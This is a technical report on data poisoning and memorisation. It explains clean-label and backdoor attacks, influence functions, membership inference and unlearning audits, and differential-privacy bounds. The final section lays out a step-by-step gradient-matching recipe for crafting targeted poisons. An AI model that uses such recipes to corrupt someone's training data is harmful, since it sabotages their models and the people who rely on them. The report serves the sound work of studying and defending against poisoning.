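# Data poisoning by small changes to training inputs, as an attack and as a test of memorisation

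## What data poisoning and memorisation are, and how each is measured

Data poisoning is the alteration or addition of training data so that the trained model behaves differently. In a set of training photographs, one in a hundred may be poisoned, with changes so slight that a human checker would still give each photograph the same label. Memorisation is a model's dependence on a particular training sample, beyond what it would have learned from the others. Security researchers have mostly studied poisoning as an attack, while memorisation has worried people who work on privacy, because a model that depends on one patient's record can reveal that the record was in the training data. Poisoning can also be used to test for memorisation. Someone who alters a few training samples and records the changes can look for their effects in the trained model to find out whether it still depends on those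 samples.

### Training and its two gradients

A model in this sense is a function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For classifiers the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training takes many small steps, each on a random batch of samples. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write a step in essence as

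θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · Σ ∂ℓ/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the loss on one sample, the sum runs over the batch, and η, the learning rate, is a small constant.

The derivative in that formula is the parameter gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weights while the data stay fixed. The input gradient is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. In a toy example, a model with a single weight w predicts w·x, its loss is the squared error (w·x − y)², and w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5.

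- Parameter gradient: 2(wx − y)·x = 6, so raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.06.
- Input gradient: 2(wx − y)·w = 4, so raising the input by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04.

Training uses the parameter gradient to update the model's weights and leaves the inputs unchanged. But the gradient depends on the inputs, so an attacker who changes the inputs can change the trained model. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves the toy model's weight from 2 to 1.94. If an attacker first changes the input from 3 to 3.1, the gradient becomes 7.44 and the step moves the weight to about 1.926.

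### The poisoned training set

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning in a form that covers most of the cases in this report. The attacker picks a small share of the training samples, called the poison fraction, and replaces each chosen sample (x, y), an input with its label, with (x + Δ(x), y). The perturbation Δ(x) is a vector with one entry for every number in the input. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, would contain 750 poisons at a poison fraction of 1.5%.

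The label y does not change and the altered input still looks like what it is, so the label seems correct to a human checker. This is called clean-label poisoning. Attackers often cannot change the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared database but antivirus software assigns the labels. An attacker who also controlled the labels would have a much easier job, because a few mislabelled samples would be enough.

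Researchers measure the size of Δ by its largest entry (the ℓ∞ norm), by its length (the ℓ2 norm) or, for random noise, by its variance. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, name the first two as the typical limits on clean-label poisons. Perturbations with the same largest entry can have very different lengths. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so a perturbation that shifts every value by 16/255 has a length of 16/255 × √3072, or about 3.48. A perturbation that shifts only one value by 16/255 has a length of about 0.06.

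Computers store each colour value in a picture as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 16/255 is 16 steps, or about 6% of the range. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) change each colour value by at most 16 steps, usually in less than 1% of the images, and expect the altered pictures to pass "cursory inspection". *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) likewise calls noise at 8/255 and 16/255 "hardly perceptible".

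Even small perturbations can be visible. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows a photograph of a bobsled in which an attack within 16/255 erased the kerb and added faint shapes to the white background. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people examples of altered pictures, then asked each of them to judge whether fifty bird photographs had been tampered with. The participants identified over 80% of the pictures altered at 8/255 and a majority of those altered at 4/255. They almost always missed changes of 1/255, so they were not answering "altered" every time. In a smaller blind study in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), with 120 pairs of images per condition and three annotators per pair, the annotators flagged only 0.83% of the clean-label poisons at 8/255. The studies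 used different pictures and attacks, and the examples shown to participants in the first probably mattered too. A perturbation of this size may well get past somebody labelling pictures quickly, but somebody looking for tampering will probably notice it.

### What an attacker may want

Small perturbations are better known from adversarial examples, where the attacker alters a test input to fool a trained model. A poisoner alters training inputs instead, and in a targeted attack leaves the test input unchanged. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where a visitor cannot tamper with the picture but might have planted something in the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must both poison the training set and place a trigger in the test input.

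The aim of the attack settles how much the attacker needs to know and how anyone would measure success.

| Aim | What the attacker must know | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | The test input in question, and enough about the victim's model to compute parameter gradients on a similar one | The model gives that input the attacker's chosen label; accuracy on everything else holds up |
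| Indiscriminate poisoning | The training data, or a substitute from the same source, and the type of model | Accuracy falls across the whole test set |
| Backdoor | A trigger that can also go into test inputs; for a plain patch with a changed label, little or nothing about the model | Inputs with the trigger get the chosen label; inputs without it get normal predictions |
| Gaussian poisoning | The exact noise in each poison and, later, the trained model's input gradients | The recorded noise correlates with those gradients, while test accuracy barely moves |

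The last row describes an auditor's tool more than an attack, since the noise does not push predictions in any useful direction. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, is the easiest to notice. NIST observes that ordinary monitoring of accuracy will usually reveal it. The same monitoring does not reveal a targeted attack.

A threat model specifies what an attacker or auditor knows, can change and wants, and success rates are hard to interpret without one. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* knows the victim network's architecture but not its random starting weights, the order of the batches or the random crops and flips of the training images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who also knows the clean training data and the training scheme. They want to measure the strongest threat,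 and attacks that rely on a substitute model are much less effective.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks against 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes and retrained the victim model eight times for each attack. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of their trials.

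### From support vector machines to clean-label attacks

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms; attacks on spam filters followed. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced a gradient-based attack. They attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin, trained on 100 images of handwritten digits. They copied an image, flipped its label, and then changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss on held-out data. In the runs they show, adding this single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, and presented the result as a worst case. A human checker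 might also have caught the point because its label was false.

Neural networks at first seemed harder to poison, and *MetaPoison* (2020) cites a 2017 study that reached that conclusion. Also in 2017, Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which NIST counts as the first backdoor attack. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. Shafahi and colleagues then developed a clean-label attack, which needs no false labels. They kept a network's ready-made features fixed and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned image made the model misclassify a chosen picture in all 1,099 trials, while average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. They acknowledge that this setting made the attack easier, because the layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples. When they retrained every layer, they needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a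 faint overlay of the target picture, to reach success rates of up to 60%. *MetaPoison* reported the first clean-label success against networks trained from random weights, and *Witches' Brew* extended it to ImageNet, a far larger image collection, later in 2020.

### Memorisation as a difference between two models

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed what he believed to be the first formal definition of memorising a label. For training sample i it is

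mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i]

where both probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose that someone has labelled a picture of a truck "frog". A large network that trains on the picture might return "frog" for it in 98 runs out of 100, and a network that trains on everything else in 2 out of 100. The score is then 0.96. A typical picture of a frog might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the other frogs teach the model all it needs. Feldman would count a label as memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, restates the definition as the influence of a sample on its own correct prediction.

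Measuring this directly would mean retraining many times for every sample, or millions of runs for a set of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated it by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing, for every sample, the models that had used it with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for an equally large random set. The gap is modest, but if memorised images were mostly useless, one would expect removing them to lower accuracy less than removing random images.

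Feldman's explanation is that real data contain many small subpopulations, such as an unusual bird photographed from an odd angle, and a training set will hold exactly one example of some of them. Fitting that example improves accuracy if similar pictures appear in the test data, but gains nothing if the example is an outlier or an error. These cases can't be distinguished from a single example, so an algorithm has to fit both to get the benefit. In one of Feldman's numerical examples, about 17% of samples appear only once, and an algorithm that fails to fit them falls about 7 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports support from both image and language studies, but warns that memorised errors can lower accuracy where labels are very noisy.

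In the same experiments, Feldman and Zhang also estimated the effect of each training image on the model's prediction for each test image. They found 1,462 ImageNet test images that depended markedly on a memorised training image of the same class. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had such an effect. In targeted poisoning, an attacker tries to create this kind of dependence in order to cause a wrong prediction.

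Memorisation in Feldman's sense differs from verbatim recall. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) distinguishes label memorisation from the exact memorisation that researchers study in language models. Extraction is a further step, in which an attacker recovers whole training examples from a model. A classifier can depend heavily on a photograph even if nobody can recover the photograph from it.

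Overfitting is more closely related to memorisation. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, which is the usual sign of overfitting. But unlike overfitting, which is a fault of a whole model and implies lower test accuracy, memorisation is a property of individual samples and can raise test accuracy.

### Membership inference

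An outsider seldom has thousands of retrained models to compare, but can try to guess from one model whether a given sample was in its training set. This is called membership inference. Carlini and colleagues define it as a game in which a challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training sample or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to tell which it is. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the sample and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold, since training lowers the loss on members.

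The share of correct guesses is a poor measure of a membership inference attack. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss attack on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, and it guessed correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most certain, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members but could not reliably identify members. The paper also compares two hypothetical attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time overall. One endangers people because it identifies 0.1% of them with certainty, though it guesses at random for the rest. The other endangers no one because it is only slightly better than chance for every person.

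They therefore recommend the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose a test scores 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the tester sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 10 non-members, an FPR of 1%. If it also flags 10 members, its TPR is 1%, no better than chance. If it flags 30 members, its TPR is 3%. By this standard the loss attack failed, with a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. TPR at low FPR is still a primary measure in *LeakBoost* (2026), a recent attack.

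Carlini and colleagues' attack found about ten times as many training-set members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks. It trains extra models with and without the sample, then checks which group's losses on that sample are closer to the real model's loss. This is close to Feldman's comparison, but it uses the loss instead of whether the model predicts the correct label, and it requires a similar amount of retraining.

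### Unlearning, and the trace a poison leaves

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if certain samples had never been used in training. One motive is privacy law, since people may demand the deletion of their data, and another is removing poisons. The samples to be unlearned form the forget set, and the rest of the training set is the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone is sure to work, but for a large model it often takes too much computation. Most unlearning methods therefore make an approximate update that needs less computation, and they are judged against the model retrained from scratch, called the retraining baseline.

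A baseline is necessary because poor performance on the forget set does not by itself show that a model has unlearned it. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any pictures of frogs should fail on frogs, but one retrained without a few random pictures should classify those pictures about as well as before. Evaluators have therefore relied on membership inference. If unlearning is perfect, the forgotten samples look like samples the model never trained on, and the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold.

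Poisons offer another way to check what a model has retained. A poison can change a prediction only if the trained model differs from the one that training would have produced without it, so if an attack still works after unlearning, the model has retained something of the poison. A failed attack does not show that the poison is gone, because a model may retain something of a sample while all its predictions stay the same. Feldman's difference would miss such a case. An ordinary image of a frog gets the label "frog" whether or not it was in the training set, so it scores near zero even if noise in its pixels has slightly changed the weights. Gaussian poisoning is designed to detect this kind of trace. The auditor keeps a record of the noise and compares it with the model's input gradients, using an average called the Gaussian Unlearning Score.

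## Theory of how a change to a training input changes the model

When an attacker alters one training input, the weights that minimise the loss shift slightly. Calculus gives an estimate of that shift without retraining, and the estimate explains why a carefully chosen perturbation changes the model far more than random noise of the same size.

### The effect of moving one input

Suppose that training on n samples has found the weights θ with the lowest mean loss. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the parameter gradients of the n samples cancel out. An attacker now moves one input x by δ and leaves its label alone. The parameter gradient of that sample changes by about ∇x∇θℓ δ, the gradients no longer cancel, and the minimum moves. The change in the weights, Δθ, has to restore the balance:

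(1/n) ∇x∇θℓ δ + H Δθ ≈ 0

Solving for Δθ gives

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇x∇θℓ δ

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derived this formula for machine learning models. It extends influence functions, a tool that statisticians developed mainly in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how a fitted model changes when one data point gets slightly more or less weight. Each factor has a plain meaning:

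- ∇x∇θℓ is a table with a row for every weight and a column for every input value. It gives the rate at which the sample's parameter gradient changes as the input changes. In the toy model of the previous section this rate was 14, so moving the input by 0.1 should raise the gradient by 1.4. It actually rose by 1.44, from 6 to 7.44.
- H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the mean loss with respect to the weights, and so describes how sharply the loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.
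- 1/n reflects the fact that the sample is only one of n. The minus sign is there because the weights move against the gradient.

A least-squares fit shows how good the estimate is. The line y = wx passes through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) when w = 1. An attacker moves the last input from 3 to 3.1 and keeps its label at 3. With the squared error (wx − y)² as the loss, H is the average of 2x² over the three points, or 28/3. The mixed derivative is 2(2wx − y) = 6. The formula then gives

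Δw ≈ −(1/3) × (3/28) × 6 × 0.1 ≈ −0.0214

and predicts w ≈ 0.9786. Refitting the line gives 14.3/14.61 ≈ 0.9788. For a larger move, from 3 to 4, the formula predicts 0.786 and refitting gives 0.810. The perturbation is ten times as large and the error about a hundred times as large, as one would expect from an estimate that ignores curvature in δ. The choice of sample matters too: moving the first input by 0.1 would shift w by only about 0.007.

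An attacker usually cares about a prediction and not about the weights themselves. To get the change in the loss L on a test point, one multiplies the shift in the weights by the parameter gradient of that loss:

ΔL ≈ −(1/n) (∇θL)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θℓ δ

With w = 1, the loss at the test point (2, 3) is 1 and its gradient with respect to w is −4, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 4 × 0.0214, or 0.0857. When the line is refitted, the loss rises by 0.0867.

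### Why crafted perturbations are strong and random ones weak

The terms to the left of δ in the last formula multiply out to a single vector g, with one entry for each input value, and the effect on the test loss is the inner product g · δ. An attacker who may change each value by at most a fixed amount does best to change every value by that full amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of g. Koh and Liang made poisoned photographs by repeating steps of this kind.

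To first order, the effects of several poisons on the test loss add up. If each of k poisons can change the loss by c, an attacker who makes all the changes go in the same direction can change it by kc in total. If each poison raises or lowers the loss at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total change is typically about √k × c. With 750 poisons, the total is 750c when the changes are aligned and typically about 27c when they are random.

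The same cancellation happens within each image. The 750 poisoned CIFAR-10 images contain 2,304,000 colour values. If all these values mattered equally, changes of one unit each would add up to 2,304,000 units if aligned and about 1,500 if random, so the crafted perturbation would be about 1,500 times as strong. The advantage is smaller for real images, because some values matter much more than others, but it is still large enough that the attacker can work with a poor estimate of g. In the idealised case, a perturbation that achieves only a tenth of the greatest possible effect would still be about 150 times as strong as typical noise.

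Gaussian poisoning barely changes test accuracy because the noise shifts the weights in a direction unrelated to any particular prediction.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

The formula gives the best direction for a small change. A poisoner wants the best perturbations for a whole set of samples, within a limit on their size. This is one optimisation problem inside another:

choose Δ to minimise A(θ*(Δ)), with every entry of Δ within the limit,

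where θ*(Δ) = the weights that minimise the mean loss on the poisoned training set.

The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training. In the outer problem, the attacker minimises an objective A, which depends on the attack's aim. In targeted poisoning, A is the loss on the chosen test input with the attacker's label. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants to maximise the loss on fresh data, so A is the negative of that loss. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) formulate indiscriminate poisoning this way in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. The 2012 attack on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues also fits this form, and Koh and Liang call their own attack mathematically equivalent to it.

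For a support vector machine with 100 training images, solving the inner problem takes very little time. For a deep network, every candidate Δ needs a full training run, and there are millions of pixel values to choose. Gradients narrow the search, but computing them involves the Hessian, which for a network with ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid building this matrix by solving for the product of H⁻¹ and the test point's gradient through repeated multiplications, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. They then reuse the result for every training sample. This makes the formula practical to compute, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a minimum.

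The alternative is to differentiate through the training run, applying the chain rule backwards from the final weights to the first step. Engstrom and colleagues note that doing this directly would require terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few intermediate states and reruns the stretches of training between them. If it splits the run into ten parts, then each part into ten more, and so on, a run of 1,000 steps needs about four passes through training, plus a backward pass that takes more computation than usual. This yields the exact gradient for one version of the poisons, so the whole procedure has to be repeated each time the attacker adjusts them.

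Even exact gradients may not help. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation, because the result of training varied too erratically with the data. They had to make training smoother, for instance by scaling down the network's final output and moving its normalisation layers. An attacker cannot change the victim's training in this way. The outer problem is also not convex, so following gradients may lead only to a local optimum. Practical attacks therefore replace the inner problem with something easier to compute, such as the gradient matching in *Witches' Brew*.

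### How accurate the formula is in deep networks

The derivation assumes either that the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, or that training has settled at a proper minimum. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the loss surfaces of these networks are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train them to convergence. H may then have no inverse, or its inverse may describe a point that is not a minimum. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which changes what the formula estimates.

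Researchers mostly test influence functions by deleting training samples, retraining, and comparing the actual change in test loss with the predicted one. The two match well where the assumptions hold, as Koh and Liang found for logistic regression, a convex model, on 55,000 MNIST images. For a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 weights, and they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch, which makes agreement easier.

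*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested models trained on datasets ranging from the tiny Iris set to ImageNet. Influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deeper ones, and their accuracy also depended on the test point and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the estimates match full retraining poorly. They closely match roughly the change that would follow if the sample lost its weight while the model had to stay near its present weights and predictions. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five doubtful assumptions and concluded that most can be dealt with. The exception is that two training runs drift apart after a small change to the data, even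 with all randomness fixed, so the predictive power of influence fades as training goes on.

Poor agreement could mean that first-order estimates are wrong for deep networks, or only that the usual approximations compute them badly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested these explanations separately in *MAGIC*. They fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, made training smooth, and used REPLAY to compute the exact derivative of a test loss with respect to each sample's weight. They then removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The exact derivative scored 0.96 and the best earlier approximations about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a fine-tuned language model, the exact derivative scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat disadvantages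 those methods, because they aim to predict an average over training runs. But it shows that the first-order theory can be accurate for a deep network when the change is small. Accuracy fell when they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

A separate difficulty is that training is random. Two runs on identical data give different models, so a sample has no single well-defined effect on the trained model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying how a sample changes the whole distribution of models that training might produce. In one of the paper's small regression examples, removing a certain point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The paper also proves, without assuming convexity, that under some conditions influence functions approximate the exact derivative through a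 long enough training run. This may explain why the formula is often useful even where its original assumptions fail.

The exact method also has limits. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step backwards through training. This compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative made the scores finite, but their rank correlation with retraining was 0.17–0.22, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the same method's correlation was 0.86–0.99. For cheaper methods that also follow the training run, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the two factors that govern the error of the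 algorithm itself.

Lee and colleagues also compared the rankings of individual blocks of training text across runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and found correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A poisoning attacker cannot know the victim's random seed, so a sample's effect in one run is of little use. The attacker has to find perturbations that change the model in the same way in most runs. The patterns that did recur in these experiments involved whole types of data, such as worked examples.

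Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the samples with the highest influence scores contain what the model needed to learn. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern or fact from the training text, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test items that only the original model got right. They then measured what share of the ten most influential sentences for each item came from the removed set. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for another, and it was at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, for instance because they named one of the two things the fact connects. An attacker could use influence scores like these to find promising material, but a defender would have trouble using them to prove which sample caused a prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Δ-Influence* that standard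 influence estimates often fail to trace a wrong prediction to the poisoned samples that caused it.

Most of these tests delete samples instead of altering them as a poisoner would. The closest evidence on alteration comes from Infusion, a 2026 attack that uses influence functions to choose and perturb training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in vision models, and its effects shrink with longer training in transformers and language models. This fits the theory's weakness on long training runs, which drift apart. This result does not show that language models resist poisoning in general, since an attack can fail because its influence estimates are inaccurate.

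### A limit on what poisons can do

Influence functions estimate what a particular poison will do. Differential privacy limits what any poison can do, however clever the attacker. It applies to training procedures that involve randomness, usually noise that the developer adds to the gradients. A procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in a single sample, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

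Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If training is ε-differentially private, altering or omitting one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Replacing k samples one at a time turns a clean training set into one with k poisons, so together the poisons multiply that probability by at most e^(kε).

Suppose that ε = 1 and that a face recognition model trained on clean data would have a 1% chance of accepting a certain impostor. A single poison can raise this chance to at most 2.7%, because e¹ ≈ 2.7. This limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the data. With five poisons, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the bound no longer rules out near-certain success. With 750 poisons, the factor is e⁷⁵⁰, so the bound is far above 1 and therefore useless. To keep the factor at 2.7 for 750 poisons, the developer would need ε ≈ 0.0013, which requires far more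 noise.

The same guarantee limits Feldman's memorisation score, which compares training with and without one sample. Including the sample can change the chance of a correct answer on it, and the chance of a wrong one, by at most a factor of e^ε. The score can therefore be at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1 this is 0.46, just below the 0.5 at which Feldman would count a label as memorised. The result for the mislabelled truck in the previous section, 98% with the sample and 2% without it, is possible only if ε is at least 3.9.

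The same bound applies to memorisation and poisoning because both are differences between training runs on slightly different data. If no single sample can change the probability of any outcome by much, then adding a sample can only slightly raise the chance that the model predicts that sample's label or misclassifies a target. However, a very stable training procedure cannot fit the one-off examples that, according to Feldman, improve accuracy.

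Differential privacy gives a worst-case bound, and most samples are far from the worst case. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate privacy loss for each sample from the size of its parameter gradients during noisy training. This loss bounds how far the distribution of trained models can shift when training omits that sample. Samples with small gradients have much tighter bounds than ε alone would suggest, but a poisoner has good reason to pick samples with large gradients. Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression likewise gives more influence to samples that the model fits badly.

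However, a model can pass any test for memorisation of individual samples and still be open to an attack that spreads its effect over hundreds of them. With ε = 0.01, no memorisation score can exceed 0.005, so the model hardly depends on any one sample. But the bound for 750 poisons is a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800, which would allow an outcome with a probability of one in 1,800 to become almost certain.

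## Experiments with perturbations that aim at one chosen prediction

In the usual clean-label form of targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses one test image, the target, and a wrong label for it, then perturbs training images that correctly have that label. The main methods date from 2017 to 2021, but researchers were still testing defences against them in 2026.

### Attacks through fixed features

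In 2017, Koh and Liang used their influence formula for an attack of this kind on a dog-and-fish task where only the last layer is retrained. They changed each colour value in a poison by at most 2 of the 255 steps and, according to Shafahi and colleagues, succeeded 57% of the time. Shafahi and colleagues later used a method called feature collision on the same task, and it never failed, even under the same limit.

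The fixed layers turn a picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features, and the last layer separates dogs from fish by a flat boundary in the space of these features. Suppose that the target t is a fish and the attacker wants the model to call it a dog. Starting from a picture b of a dog, the attacker searches for a poison x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x, and β is a constant. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target, and the second keeps the poison looking like the original dog, so a human checker labels it "dog". To fit that label, retraining has to move the boundary until the poison lies on the dog side. The target has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side as well. In the experiments, a single poison turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the retrained model gave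 the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%.

The attack is much weaker when training can change the features. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer, the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed, which returned the poison's features to those of its own class and left the target's features where they were. They therefore needed dozens of poisons, each overlaid with the target image. They made the poisons from varied pictures so that the network could not easily learn features that separated the target from all of them.

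Feature collision also requires knowledge of the victim's network, since two pictures with the same features in one network may have quite different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with a method called Convex Polytope. The attacker surrounds the target with several poisons, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

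f(t) ≈ Σ cⱼ f(xⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

If a last layer with flat boundaries gives all the poisons the same label, it must also give that label to every point in the region between them. But the target may lie close to the edge of that region, where a small change in the features can put it outside. In Bullseye Polytope, a successor from 2020, the attacker places the target near the centre. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe this version as transferring more reliably between networks.

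### From MetaPoison to gradient matching

An attacker who wants to poison a network trained from random weights has to account for the whole training run. MetaPoison, from 2020, approximates the two-level problem of the previous section. The attacker takes a partly trained network, runs two more training steps on the poisoned data, and differentiates through only those steps. The attacker averages over 24 networks that have trained for different lengths of time, so that the poisons work at every stage of training. Geiping and colleagues put the total computation for CIFAR-10 at about 8,900 passes through the training set, while their victim networks trained for only 40 passes. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor.

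Their own method, gradient matching, needs less than four hours. Its starting point is what an attacker would do without any restrictions, which is to put the target into the training set with the wrong label. Training would then follow the parameter gradient of that mislabelled sample,

g = ∇θ ℓ(target, wrong label)

and so lower the loss on the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't insert this sample, but can perturb other images until their parameter gradients add up to a vector with the same direction as g. If there are P poisons with perturbations Δ₁ to Δ_P, this vector is

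p = Σ ∇θ ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ)

and the attacker chooses the perturbations to minimise

B = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between g and p. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A training step on the poisons changes the weights by −ηp, where η is the learning rate and p is the poisons' gradient. To first order, this changes the attacker's loss by −η(g · p), where g is the gradient of that loss. Suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and g = (3, 4). If p = (4, 3), the cosine between the gradients is 0.96 and the step lowers the attacker's loss by 0.24. Training on the mislabelled target itself would lower it by 0.25. If p = (−4, 3), the gradients are at right angles and the loss doesn't change. The attack only needs the victim to train normally on correctly labelled images,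 because each step that fits the poisons also moves the model towards the attacker's label.

In real training the clean images contribute to the gradient too, so the total gradient has to be aligned with g. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive value, and the steps are small enough, then the attacker's loss keeps falling and its gradient tends to zero. This doesn't guarantee success, since the loss could level off before the prediction changes. The proof also assumes alignment at all the weights that training passes through, while the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of weights. In their measurements the alignment did carry over to other weights, as the average cosine stayed positive throughout a poisoned training run but turned negative after an early phase in a clean run.

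The attacker matches the gradients' directions and ignores their lengths because the lengths vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues instead minimised the squared distance between the two gradients, the success rate fell from 91% to 61%, although squared distance worked better in very narrow networks.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train a clean network, or download one, and keep its weights fixed.
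2. Choose the target and the wrong label, and pick P training images that rightly carry that label.
3. Give each of these images a random perturbation within the limit.
4. Shift, crop and flip the perturbed images at random, as the victim's training code will probably do, and compute B.
5. Adjust the perturbations to lower B, and cut back any value that exceeds the limit.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 250 adjustments.
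7. Start again from new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest B.
8. Release the poisons with their original labels.

Step 5 uses the same mixed derivative, ∇x∇θℓ, as the influence formula, but leaves out the inverse Hessian. It also uses only the poisons, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. This explains most of the saving in computation.

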